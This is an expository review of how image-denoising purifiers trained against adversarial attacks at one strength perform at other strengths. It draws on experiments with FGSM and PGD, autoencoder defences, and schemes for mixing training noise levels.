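In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues trained four kinds of network, including a U-Net, to remove Gaussian noise from photographs. All four denoised well at noise levels within their training range and much worse outside it. One network, trained on noise levels from σ = 0 to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, did badly at σ = 90.

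Mohan and colleagues also measured how much networks corrected their inputs after training on noise levels from 0 to 30 and from 0 to 55. Above the training range, the correction was much smaller than the noise, so these networks under-corrected, as the one-number denoiser does. They attribute this to the constants, or bias terms, that each layer adds, and *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) still describes networks with such terms as collapsing above their training noise. Both training ranges start at zero, so the measurements don't test for over-correction.

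### The same mismatch with an attack

For FGSM there is a counterpart to Tweedie's formula. Let s be the attack's sign pattern, a list of +1s and −1s with one entry for each pixel value. Ignoring values clipped at black or white, the attacked image is x′ = x + εs, so x = x′ − εs and the conditional mean is

E[x | x′] = x′ − ε · E[s | x′]

The correction is the training ε multiplied by E[s | x′], the denoiser's estimate of the signs. If the denoiser gives an entry probability 1 of being +1, it subtracts the full ε. If the probability is 0.9, the expected sign is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it subtracts 0.8ε.

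Consider an idealised denoiser that has trained at 8/255, identifies every sign correctly and always subtracts 8/255 times the pattern. The residual perturbation is then

(test strength − 8/255) · s

At a test strength of 8/255, the denoiser removes the whole perturbation. At 16/255, it removes half, and the remaining 8/255 still points in the attacker's direction. At 2/255, it subtracts too much and leaves 6/255 in the opposite direction, so the purified image is three times as far from the clean image as the attacked image was. For any attack weaker than 4/255, this denoiser increases the distance to the clean image.

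Under-correction is probably more harmful than over-correction. FGSM moves the input along s because this raises the classifier's loss, so a small step the other way should lower it. Over-correction by this idealised denoiser might therefore even help the classifier. This fits the results of Liao and colleagues, whose logit-loss denoiser over-corrected but gave far better accuracy than their pixel-loss denoiser, which under-corrected.

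This benefit depends on getting the signs right, which is harder when the attack is weak. If the idealised denoiser gets a sign wrong at a test strength of 2/255, it adds 8/255 where it should subtract, leaving an error of 10/255 in the attacker's direction. In a linear model with weights of equal size, the residual perturbation helps the attacker on balance once more than three in eight signs are wrong. Even where the sign is right, the reversed perturbation of 6/255 may be too large for the linear approximation to hold, and could then cause a new misclassification.

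Real purifiers differ from the idealised one in other ways. PGD does not move every pixel value by exactly ε, so there is no single amount to subtract. The defender may have trained on several strengths or included clean pairs. Most importantly, the network does not have to subtract a constant. If its estimate of the perturbation is roughly proportional to the perturbation in the input, it will subtract about 2/255 from an attack of 2/255, and the mismatch between training and attack strengths will do little harm.

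Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) tested this directly with weakened attacks in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*. They wanted denoisers that recover the perturbation itself, so that an investigator can study it. They trained three denoisers, without clean pairs, on ImageNet images attacked with FGSM, PGD and a third method. They then scaled each test perturbation uniformly, from 0% to 100% of its original size in steps of 20 percentage points.

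One denoiser, adapted from Denoised Smoothing, greatly overestimated the perturbation, while the other two stayed closer to its true size. Gong and colleagues report that their denoiser also kept clean images close to the originals, even though it had never trained on clean images. A network can therefore adjust its correction to some extent without training on weak attacks. The three attack methods may have helped by giving the denoiser perturbations of more than one size.

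### How little of an attack needs to remain

Under-correction would matter less if classifiers tolerated a weakened attack. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested whether they do, without using a denoiser. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs with ε between 1 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They had both the clean images and the perturbations, so they could remove a chosen share of each perturbation without damaging the photograph. They classified the resulting images with ResNet-152, a standard classifier with about 79% accuracy on clean images.

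Deleting half of an FGSM perturbation barely improved accuracy at ε = 4 or ε = 8. Deleting 80% at ε = 8 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. Even at ε = 1, deleting 80% left accuracy nearly 30 percentage points below that on clean images. But adding Gaussian noise to clean images had no obvious effect on the classifier. The attack remains harmful because the surviving values still push the classifier in the same direction and, as Liao and colleagues had found, the classifier's layers can amplify them.

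Niu and colleagues deleted 80% of the perturbation at random positions, so the remaining 20% kept its full strength. A denoiser that under-corrects is more likely to shrink the whole perturbation. Random deletion leaves about 45% of the original ℓ2 length, while shrinking every value by 80% leaves 20%. But on a linear model with weights of equal size, both leave 20% of the attack's effect.

Other results from the same study suggest that shrinking the perturbation evenly would have helped no more than random deletion. FGSM computes its sign pattern from the clean image, so the pattern is the same at every ε. Shrinking an ε = 8 perturbation evenly by 80% therefore gives the FGSM perturbation for ε = 1.6. On a smaller set of 1,000 images, Niu and colleagues measured the undefended classifier's accuracy at 16.4% for ε = 1 and 11.0% for ε = 2, so its accuracy at ε = 1.6 would probably be between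 these two figures.

Gong and colleagues found, as Liao and colleagues had, that a smaller distance to the clean image does not guarantee the right label. Their pixel-loss denoiser left purified images at an average ℓ2 distance of 9.3 from the clean ones, about half the 19.2 for the Denoised Smoothing denoiser. But the classifier gave the purified image the same label as the clean image in only 42.8% of cases, compared with 86.6% for Denoised Smoothing.

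If the idealised denoiser always subtracts 8/255, an attack at 9/255 leaves a perturbation of 1/255 in the harmful direction. This is exactly an FGSM attack at ε = 1, against which ResNet-152 was right only 16.4% of the time. A real purifier would also introduce its own errors, which might disrupt the remaining pattern or add to the damage.

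## What experiments show when the attack strength changes

Trained denoisers do not always subtract a fixed amount, so only experiments can show how much a change of attack strength harms them.

### Reading a grid of strengths

The most informative measurement is a grid of the classifier's accuracy A(s, t), where s is the attack strength used to train the purifier and t is the attack strength in the test images. Each row describes one purifier, and each column one test strength. The column t = 0 gives clean accuracy, and an extra row gives the accuracy without a purifier.

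Accuracy usually falls along a row as t rises because stronger attacks do more harm to any defence, so this fall alone does not show that a strength mismatch lowers accuracy. Measuring the effect of a mismatch requires comparing purifiers within a column, for example A(8/255, 16/255) with A(16/255, 16/255). If training at the test strength were always best, the highest value in each column would lie on the diagonal, where s = t.

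Some studies test only one pairing of training and test attack strengths per dataset. In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested a transformer-based denoiser on weaker attacks than it was trained on. They trained it at ε = 0.3 and tested it at 0.2 on MNIST, and used 0.3 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and 0.15 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Without a second denoiser trained at the test strength, we can't tell whether this mismatch hurt or improved the results.

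### Thirteen test strengths on photographs

In *AdvFilter* (2021), Huang, Guo and colleagues came much closer to a full grid. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each category, and attacked each one with 40-step PGD at twelve strengths. The strengths were 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For testing, they used photographs from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences, with 1,000 images at each strength and another 1,000 left clean. They computed the attacks against the classifier alone.

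This range is unusually wide. The common strength of 8/255 is about 0.03. Perturbations of 0.001 or less are smaller than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the attacked photograph as an ordinary image file would mostly round them away. At the other end, ε = 0.5 is enough to erase any picture.

The denoisers were U-Nets. For each pixel, the main ones predicted a small grid of weights, called a kernel, and replaced the pixel's value with the weighted sum of the old values at and around it, instead of subtracting an estimated perturbation. A kernel with all its weight on the central pixel leaves that pixel unchanged, while kernels that spread their weight evenly blur the image.

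Huang and colleagues trained one such filtering denoiser on all twelve attack strengths and another on only the strongest. They don't list the strengths for the second, but the parts of their other networks that handle the strongest attacks were trained at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They also built a network with four heads (separate output layers on a shared U-Net), each trained on three neighbouring strengths. All these denoisers used a pixel loss.

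The table gives the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, in per cent. The ranges under the heads are their training strengths.

| Test ε | No purifier | All strengths | Strongest only | Head 1 (0.0001–0.0005) | Head 2 (0.001–0.005) | Head 3 (0.01–0.05) | Head 4 (0.1–0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 91.3 | 92.8 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 79.2 |
| 0.0001 | 86.6 | 89.9 | 79.1 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 87.9 | 78.8 |
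| 0.0003 | 73.3 | 82.9 | 78.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.0005 | 60.5 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 63.1 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 77.8 |
| 0.001 | 26.8 | 48.4 | 75.8 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 37.5 | 75.9 |
| 0.003 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 69.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 69.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 63.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 63.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.4 | 52.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.7 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.1 | 29.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29.7 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 7.6 | 16.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.3 |
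| 0.1 | 0 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's text gives 26.8% as the undefended accuracy at ε = 0.003, but its tables have this figure at 0.001.)

The strongest-only denoiser lowers clean accuracy by 12 points, but at ε = 0.003 it keeps accuracy at 69.4%, compared with 4.5% for the all-strengths denoiser. At 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the two score 29.8% and 3.1%. The strongest-only denoiser is nearly useless at the strengths it was trained on, scoring 4.8% at 0.1 and 0.1% at 0.3, both below the all-strengths denoiser.

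For weak and medium attacks, the best head is one that trained on attacks many times stronger. Head 3 is the best of the four on clean images and on attacks up to 0.0003, and head 4 is the best from 0.0005 to 0.3. Heads can also do badly at the strengths they trained on. Head 2 trained on attacks of strength 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, but at these strengths it is at most two points better than no purifier. Head 3 scores 0% at all three strengths it trained on.

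The heads share most of their layers, so they are not four independent denoisers. The sharing probably matters little for head 4, which scores within half a point of the separately trained strongest-only denoiser.

These results don't contradict the theory that a denoiser has the lowest error at its training strength, because that error is the distance from the clean image, while the table reports accuracy. But they do show that matching the training strength to the expected attack doesn't always give the best accuracy.

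### Why training on strong attacks can help against weaker ones

Huang and colleagues suspect that the all-strengths denoiser has trouble recognising medium attacks. Small and large perturbations look very different, so the network can easily choose suitable kernels for them, but medium perturbations resemble both. This fits the table, where the all-strengths denoiser falls to 0.4% at ε = 0.01 and recovers to 27.8% at 0.3.

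Two of their results count against this explanation. The output layers of heads 2 and 3 were trained only on medium strengths, so they had fewer strengths to distinguish, but they did no better. Accuracy also does not recover at large strengths on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with an all-strengths denoiser keeps falling as the attack gets stronger, from 90.0% on clean images to 43.7% at 0.01, 8.4% at 0.03 and 0.1% at 0.3.

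The image-quality figures in the paper suggest another explanation. Huang and colleagues measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when an image is closer to the original. If e is the root-mean-square difference between the two images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, then

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(e)

For attacks at ε = 0.003, the outputs of the all-strengths denoiser had an average PSNR of 32.340 decibels. This corresponds to an error of

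e = 10^(−32.340/20) ≈ 0.024

The attack changed no pixel value by more than 0.003, but the error after purification was about 0.024, eight times as large. Clean images had a PSNR of 32.375 decibels after purification, which also corresponds to an error of about 0.024. Almost all of the error at ε = 0.003 therefore came from the denoiser's own changes to the photograph, and the perturbation could account for only about 1.5% of the squared error.

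The pixel loss is therefore nearly the same whether the denoiser removes such a perturbation or leaves it in place. This is an inference from the reported averages, and Huang and colleagues do not make it. They also trained with absolute differences instead of squared ones, so the 1.5% figure is only a rough guide to the effect on training.

The same reasoning may explain why the first two heads had so little effect. For head 1, returning the attacked image unchanged gives an average error of at most 0.0005. Any smoothing strong enough to disrupt the attack would also blur edges and textures, producing a larger error. The error is therefore lowest when the head changes almost nothing, which is consistent with the accuracies of heads 1 and 2 being close to those without a purifier. This explains head 3 less well, because at ε = 0.05 leaving the image unchanged could produce a larger error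 than smoothing it.

At strengths of 0.1 and above, leaving images unchanged gives a large training loss, so the denoiser learns to change them heavily. If these changes are mostly smoothing, they would remove fine detail from clean photographs, which could explain the lost 12 points. They would also break up weak perturbations that the denoiser never trained on. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purifiers smooth a perturbation more often than they reverse it, which is consistent with this explanation. The same smoothing would leave too much of a 0.3 perturbation in the image.

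Huang and colleagues trained the same filtering network on all twelve strengths with a feature loss instead of a pixel loss. This raised accuracy from 48.4% to 54.9% at ε = 0.001 and from 4.5% to 8.5% at 0.003, so the pixel loss explains only part of the problem. The strongest-only denoiser reached 69.4% at 0.003 with a pixel loss, so heavy smoothing seems to matter more than the choice of loss. Comparing that denoiser with a plain blur that lowers clean accuracy by the same amount would be a good test of this.

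Neither explanation accounts for the results under strong attacks. At ε = 0.3, the denoiser trained only on strong attacks scored 0.1%, while the one trained on all attack strengths scored 27.8%. Perhaps the weaker examples helped the network learn what an undamaged photograph looks like.

The results also depend on the attack and on the choice of training strengths. One denoiser in the study by Huang and colleagues follows the design of HGD, with a feature loss. It scored 0% at ε = 0.05, although Liao and colleagues had reported 67.4% at 16/255, or about 0.063. Liao and colleagues used six times as many photographs, and their iterative attacks took at most eight steps, compared with 40 in the later study. Only four of the later study's twelve strengths fall within HGD's training range of 1/255 to 16/255, while five are weaker and three are stronger.

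An adversarially trained ResNet50 was far less sensitive to attack strength. Huang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 62.8% on clean images, 62.4% at ε = 0.03, 55.8% at 0.1 and 14.8% at 0.3. The strongest-only denoiser with an ordinary classifier did better than this ResNet50 up to ε = 0.005 and worse from 0.01 onwards. Adding a filtering denoiser in front of the adversarially trained classifier raised accuracy at 0.3 to 45.5% and lowered it by about one point at most at weaker strengths. The combination's accuracy at ε = 0.3 changed little between 10 and 90 PGD steps.

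### Handwritten digits and clothing

The failure is less severe in experiments on small greyscale images. In *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018) trained a single autoencoder on 60,000 clean MNIST digits and 60,000 digits attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.25. They tested it at attack strengths from 0 to 0.5, with an attacker who did not know about the autoencoder.

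At the training strength, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 2.55% to 95.96%. Across all the test strengths, it raised average accuracy from 13.76% to 95.55%. That average is close to the classifier's 98% accuracy on clean digits, which leaves little room for a large drop at one end of the range. Even if accuracy had been 98% at nine-tenths of the strengths, it would still have averaged about 73% at the rest.

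The near-binary pixels of MNIST probably explain much of this. Nearly every original value is close to 0 or 1, so an attacked value of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.4 most likely started at 0, whichever ε the attacker used. The best correction therefore hardly depends on the attack strength until ε approaches 0.5. In a photograph, each of these attacked values could have come from many original values. FGSM also makes denoising easier because it uses the same pattern of signs for a given image at every strength.

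Changing the perturbation's pattern reduced accuracy more than changing its size. When Sahay and colleagues computed the FGSM attacks on a different network, average accuracy with the autoencoder fell by about 17 points to 78.37%. They also tried a one-step attack that follows the gradient instead of its signs and limits the perturbation's ℓ2 length to 3.5. An FGSM perturbation of 0.25 on all 784 pixels has an ℓ2 length of 7, so these attacks were at most half as long as those in training. Average accuracy was still only 85.30%.

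In their follow-up, *A Computationally Efficient Method for Defending Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks*, Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2019) attacked half of the training images at ε = 0.25 and half at 0.5, and again added the clean originals. They chose these two strengths because the pair worked best over the test range, 0.01 to 0.5. Average retained accuracy, the share of initially correct answers that remained correct after attack and defence, was 96.16% on MNIST and 85.23% on Fashion-MNIST.

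The main defence discarded the decoder and used a new classifier trained on the autoencoder's 47-number code. This retained 97.14% and 85.52% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 75.86% and 63.30% when the attacks were computed on a different network. On MNIST the losses were most visible above ε = 0.25, even though the training set included attacks at 0.5. Training on attacks of a given strength therefore did not guarantee good results against unfamiliar attacks of the same strength.

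Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Robust Image Classification*, tested convolutional autoencoders at more strengths, but did not state the strengths they trained on. With an autoencoder trained on FGSM examples, a classifier's accuracy on attacked MNIST digits was as follows:

| FGSM test strength ε | No purifier | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 93.7% |
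| 0.3 | 72.8% | 92.0% |
| 0.6 | 26.2% | 86.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.9% | 87.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.1% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 | 5.3% | 35.7% |

Accuracy with the autoencoder rises slightly between ε = 0.6 and 0.8, then collapses at 1.0. The rise may mean that some training attacks had strengths near 0.8, but this is a guess. The collapse is easier to explain. If the attack clips values to the permitted range, every attacked pixel at ε = 1 becomes fully black or white depending only on the sign of the gradient, so its original value is lost.

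The autoencoder trained on PGD examples shows a sign of over-correction, as it was less accurate on clean MNIST digits (92.0%) than on digits attacked at ε = 0.05 (93.4%) or 0.1 (93.2%). The gap is larger than chance would normally produce with 10,000 test images. Accuracy on clean images fell much more on Fashion-MNIST, where the FGSM-trained autoencoder reduced it from 90.8% to 74.8%.

### Attacks stronger than those in training

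Among experiments with a known training strength, *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* shows the sharpest fall in performance when attacks exceed that strength. It compares several defences of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, against universal perturbations. These include the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN), a learned purifier, and the study's own method, which repairs only the most vulnerable features inside the classifier. Both were trained on attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

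The study reports restoration accuracy, which is the accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images divided by the accuracy on clean images alone. A defence therefore scores 0.5 if it leaves clean images unchanged but the classifier still gets every attacked image wrong.

| Test strength | No defence | PRN | Pixel deflection | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.976 |
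| 15 | 0.543 | 0.603 | 0.616 | 0.952 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.555 | 0.549 | 0.896 |
| 25 | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.854 |

These scores understate the fall. If a defence does not affect clean accuracy and has a restoration accuracy of R, its accuracy on attacked images is 2R − 1 times the clean accuracy. By this estimate, PRN preserves 87% of the clean accuracy at strength 10 but only 21% at 15, while feature regeneration preserves 95% at strength 10, 90% at 15 and 71% at 25. Adding a detector so that PRN corrects only suspicious images made almost no difference at strength 15.

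A mismatch between training and test attack strengths is the obvious explanation for PRN's fall, but some of the fall may come from the greater difficulty of strong attacks. Pixel deflection, which moves random pixels around and then applies a wavelet filter, drops almost as far even though it doesn't learn a correction from attacked images. Testing a PRN trained at strength 15 against attacks of strength 15 would separate the two causes.

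The regeneration method may get better results because it trains with the classifier's own loss on both clean and attacked images, and because it uses 2,000 synthetic perturbations made by randomly mixing 25 real ones. The comparison doesn't show which of these features matters most. People can also see the perturbations at strength 25, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed could not make them much stronger.

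### Purifiers that never trained on attacks

A purifier that learns only from ordinary images has no training ε, but it can still remove too much or too little. Image compression can serve as a purifier because it discards fine detail, and with it some of the perturbation. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested two learned compression models, ELIC and HiFiC, and the JPEG format. They used ten steps of iterative FGSM to attack a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The test images came from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished categories.

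| Purifier and classifier | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ResNet50 | 100% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| JPEG, ResNet50 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| ELIC, ResNet50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| HiFiC, ResNet50 | 98% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| None, transformer | 100% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| JPEG, transformer | 100% | 90% | 56% | 26% |
| ELIC, transformer | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
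| HiFiC, transformer | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Attack strength in this range barely affects the learned models. However, these attacks target only the classifier, and accuracy fell steeply when the attacker also accounted for the compression. The task is also easy. On 1,000 images from the full range of ImageNet categories, Räber and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images dropped more and that accuracy under attack declined more noticeably as ε grew.

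How well JPEG compression works also depends on the classifier. At the same quality setting, it protected ResNet50 well but the transformer poorly. With the transformer, lower quality settings gave better accuracy against strong attacks, but the lowest setting greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. The quality setting determines how much detail JPEG removes, and no single setting is best at every ε.

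*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) shows this trade-off most directly, using a radio-signal denoiser trained on clean signals mixed with Gaussian noise. The denoiser's start time sets how much corruption it assumes, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean), and an earlier start time produces a larger correction. The study tested a range of start times against attacks of several kinds and strengths.

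Against PGD and two related iterative attacks, robust accuracy rose and then fell as the start time moved towards 1. Starting late left part of the attack in place, and starting early damaged the signal. The best start time was earlier for stronger attacks, which is the diagonal pattern missing from the results of Huang and colleagues. One difference is that the defender sets the assumed corruption directly here, whereas a denoising autoencoder has to learn from its training loss how much to change the input.

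Accuracy rose steadily with later start times on clean signals and under three kinds of attack: DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output, and an attack that only queries the classifier. A start time chosen for strong PGD attacks therefore removes more than necessary from clean signals and from those with very small perturbations.

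## Training one purifier on many strengths

A defender who doesn't know which attack strength to expect can train one purifier on many strengths. Only the attack step of the training loop changes. For each clean input x, the defender draws ε from a distribution π(ε) and attacks the classifier at that strength to get x′ = x + δ.

With squared error, training now minimises the average of ‖g(x + δ) − x‖₂² over both images and strengths. If π puts all its weight on one value, this is ordinary single-strength training. Any weight on ε = 0 adds clean pairs to the training data.

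With FGSM, varying the strength takes almost no extra computation, because the defender can compute the sign pattern once per image and multiply it by any ε. PGD recomputes the gradient along a path that depends on ε, so each strength needs its own run.

### Choosing the range and the mix

Training on a wide range of strengths prepares the purifier for more attacks but usually makes it worse at each of them. *Pivotal Auto-Encoder via Self-Normalizing ReLU* (2024) notes that a denoiser trained on many levels of random noise is generally worse than one trained for a specific noise distribution. Leaving out the extremes can therefore help. *On the Importance of Denoising when Learning to Compress Images* (2023) trains a network to jointly denoise and compress photographs, and reports better overall results after dropping the noisiest training images. Extreme denoising would have required a more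 complex encoder.

The spacing of the strengths matters too. Liao and colleagues drew ε uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 16 for HGD, so a quarter of their attacks had a strength of 4 or less. If they had drawn it uniformly on a logarithmic scale, about half would have been that weak. But logarithmic spacing is not enough by itself. Huang and colleagues spaced their twelve strengths roughly this way, with three for each factor of ten, and their all-strengths denoiser was almost useless against medium attacks.

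The defender must also decide how many clean inputs to include. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, found that training only on attacked inputs could lower accuracy on clean images. They added a second term to the loss:

L(g(x + δ), y) + λ · D(g(x), x)

The first term is the classifier's loss on the purified attack, and D measures how much the purifier changes a clean image. They set λ to 1 for CIFAR-10. For MNIST they set it to 0, because clean accuracy was already 99.1% with the purifier and 99.6% without it. If both terms used the same kind of loss, λ = 1 would have the same effect as making half of the training inputs clean.

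### Raising or lowering the strength during training

The mix can also change during training. *Scheduled denoising autoencoders* (2014) describes training a network first with noise heavy enough to corrupt most of the input, then lowering the noise in stages to below the level that works best for an ordinary denoising autoencoder. Heavy noise blurs the differences between images, leaving a smoother distribution that is easier to learn, and the finer structure returns as the noise falls.

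In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) calculated the schedule of training noise that gives the lowest final error at a fixed level of test noise. They studied a linear autoencoder with two hidden units and a skip connection, which adds a scaled copy of the input to the output. On synthetic data, the best training noise typically fell at first and rose moderately towards the end. On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, it rose first and then fell.

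Both kinds of schedule gave lower error than training only at the test noise level, by about 10–30% on the synthetic data and up to 40% on the digits. This is consistent with the rule that a denoiser has the lowest error at its training level, because that rule applies to a denoiser that has finished learning. The training here was short, with only 784 images for the digits. On the synthetic data, the changing noise brought the skip connection to its best value sooner.

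Mignacco and Mori optimised their schedules for one test level at a time, so their results don't show how to prepare a network for many levels. If a schedule ends with only weak attacks, the network may lose some of what it learned about strong ones. Drawing a fresh ε for every image avoids this, because each batch contains attacks from across the whole range.

### What a mixture costs

The one-number denoiser, which multiplies its input by a fixed gain a, shows what the defender gains and loses. Suppose it trains equally often on noise levels τ of 0, 0.5 and 1. Its average squared error is

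(1 − a)² + a² · (0² + 0.5² + 1²)/3

The mean of the squared noise levels is about 0.417, so the best gain is 1/1.417, or 0.706. The table compares this gain with the 0.8 gain of the specialist trained at 0.5. The excess is the error minus the lowest error any gain could achieve at that noise level.

| Test noise τ | Lowest possible error | Specialist: error | Specialist: excess | Mixture: error | Mixture: excess |
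|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.585 | 0.085 |

The mixture halves the worst excess, from 0.180 to 0.087, but more than doubles the error on clean inputs. The average error over the three levels falls only slightly, from 0.307 to 0.294. Training on a mixture therefore mostly moves error from strong noise to weak noise.

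A fixed gain exaggerates this trade, because it can't respond to the input. The mixture produces exactly the same denoiser as training at the single noise level √0.417, or about 0.65. A neural network can apply a different correction to each image. If the training set contains strengths ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the best output under squared error is

E[x | x′] = Σ P(εₖ | x′) · E[x | x′, εₖ]

The best output is an average of what the specialists for each strength would output, weighted by the probability of each strength given the image. If the image shows clearly which strength the attacker used, one weight is close to 1 and the best output is nearly that specialist's. A purifier trained on a mixture of strengths could then, in principle, match the specialist, but the network may be too small, or its training too short, to learn every correction equally well.

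### A better mix than uniform

A denoiser trained on uniformly drawn noise levels tends to fall furthest behind the specialists at low noise, because low-noise images contribute little to the average squared error. In Gnansambandam and Chan's experiments, a specialist's squared error was about 26 times as large in the highest noise band as in the lowest. A 20% increase in error at the low end therefore adds less to the training loss than a 1% increase at the high end. They designed their minimax method to correct this shortfall.

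Let R(g | σ) be the average error of denoiser g at noise level σ, and let r(σ) be the error of the best specialist at that level. Let p(σ) describe how often each level is expected in use. Gnansambandam and Chan minimise the overall error

∫ R(g | σ) p(σ) dσ

on the condition that, at every noise level,

R(g | σ) − r(σ) ≤ c

The cap c limits how far the denoiser may fall behind any specialist. To solve the problem, they give each noise level a multiplier λ(σ) ≥ 0, which acts as a price for breaking the condition there. Adding the priced violations to the objective gives

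∫ R(g | σ) [p(σ) + λ(σ)] dσ − ∫ [r(σ) + c] λ(σ) dσ

The second integral does not involve g. The first is the ordinary training loss for noise levels drawn in proportion to p(σ) + λ(σ), so the multipliers amount to a new sampling distribution. The method, called dual ascent, alternates between two updates:

gₜ₊₁ = the g that minimises ∫ R(g | σ) [p(σ) + λₜ(σ)] dσ

λₜ₊₁(σ) = max( 0, λₜ(σ) + α [R(gₜ₊₁ | σ) − r(σ) − c] )

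The first update trains the denoiser on the current mix. The second measures the denoiser's error at every level and raises the multiplier wherever the gap exceeds c, by an amount that depends on the step size α. The next round includes more examples from those levels. Where the gap is below c, the multiplier falls until it reaches zero.

A second version of the method drops both p and c and minimizes the largest gap. It uses λ alone as the sampling distribution, rescaling it after each round so that the weights sum to 1. This suits a defender who doesn't know which noise levels to expect.

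In the one-number example, this second problem has a simple solution. Training with τ = 0 in 59% of cases and τ = 1 in 41% gives a gain of 0.707 and an excess of 0.086 at both ends. The equal mix was already very close to this, although it looks much worse in relative terms because the specialist for τ = 0 makes no error.

Image researchers usually measure error by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is a relative scale, so Gnansambandam and Chan cap the ratio R(g | σ)/r(σ) instead of the difference. The sampling distribution becomes p(σ) + λ(σ)/r(σ), which gives extra weight to low noise because r(σ) is small there. A cap of 0.4 decibels allows a squared error about 10% above the specialist's.

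They tested the method on DnCNN, a 20-layer denoising network, with Gaussian noise from σ = 0 to 100 on the 0-to-255 scale. They divided the range into ten bands and trained a specialist for each. Then they ran 25 rounds of updates, each with ten training passes. The table gives the specialists' scores for five of the bands and how many decibels each all-levels denoiser lost.

| Noise band | Specialist | Loss, uniform mix | Loss, 0.4 dB cap | Loss, smallest worst gap |
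|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 38.04 dB | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10–20 | 31.73 dB | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 20–30 | 29.23 dB | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 40–50 | 26.66 dB | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 90–100 | 23.84 dB | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The lowest band supplied 10% of the training examples in the uniform mix, 32.7% with the cap and 81.3% in the last column. In the highest band, even 0.8% of the examples was enough to keep the denoiser within 0.14 decibels of the specialist.

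Gnansambandam and Chan also offer a fixed training mix that avoids the updates. For noise from 0 to 50, they allocated 70% of the examples to the lowest fifth of the range, then 15%, 8%, 5% and 2% to the next four fifths. Three different networks trained on this mix stayed reasonably close to their specialists at every level.

The proof that the method converges to the best solution requires the set of possible denoisers to be convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of any two denoisers in the set gives another denoiser in the set. Linear denoisers satisfy this, but neural networks with a fixed architecture generally don't, because the average of two networks may need a larger network to express it. For these networks, the method solves a relaxed version of the problem, and a single network isn't guaranteed to match the solution. The proof therefore doesn't explain the nearly equal losses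 in the last column, which are experimental evidence that the method works.

The method also takes much longer when the noise varies in several ways. Zhang, Kulshrestha and Metzler (2023), in *A Scalable Training Strategy for Blind Multi-Distribution Noise Removal*, combined Gaussian noise, Poisson noise and speckle, a grainy pattern produced by laser light. Ten levels of each give 1,000 combinations, and the original method needs a specialist for every one, which they estimated would take over 7,000 hours on a graphics processor. They instead trained only 18 specialists and fitted a smooth surface to their scores, which cut the total to 138.6 hours, compared with 7.5 hours for uniform sampling.

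With all three kinds of noise at their lowest level, Zhang and colleagues' specialist denoiser scored 34.7 decibels, their adaptive method 33.4 and the uniformly trained denoiser 29.3. At the highest levels, the adaptive method scored 20.0 decibels and the uniformly trained denoiser 20.8. On real photographs with little noise, the uniformly trained denoiser sometimes made the picture worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to oversmoothing, caused by very noisy examples dominating the training loss.

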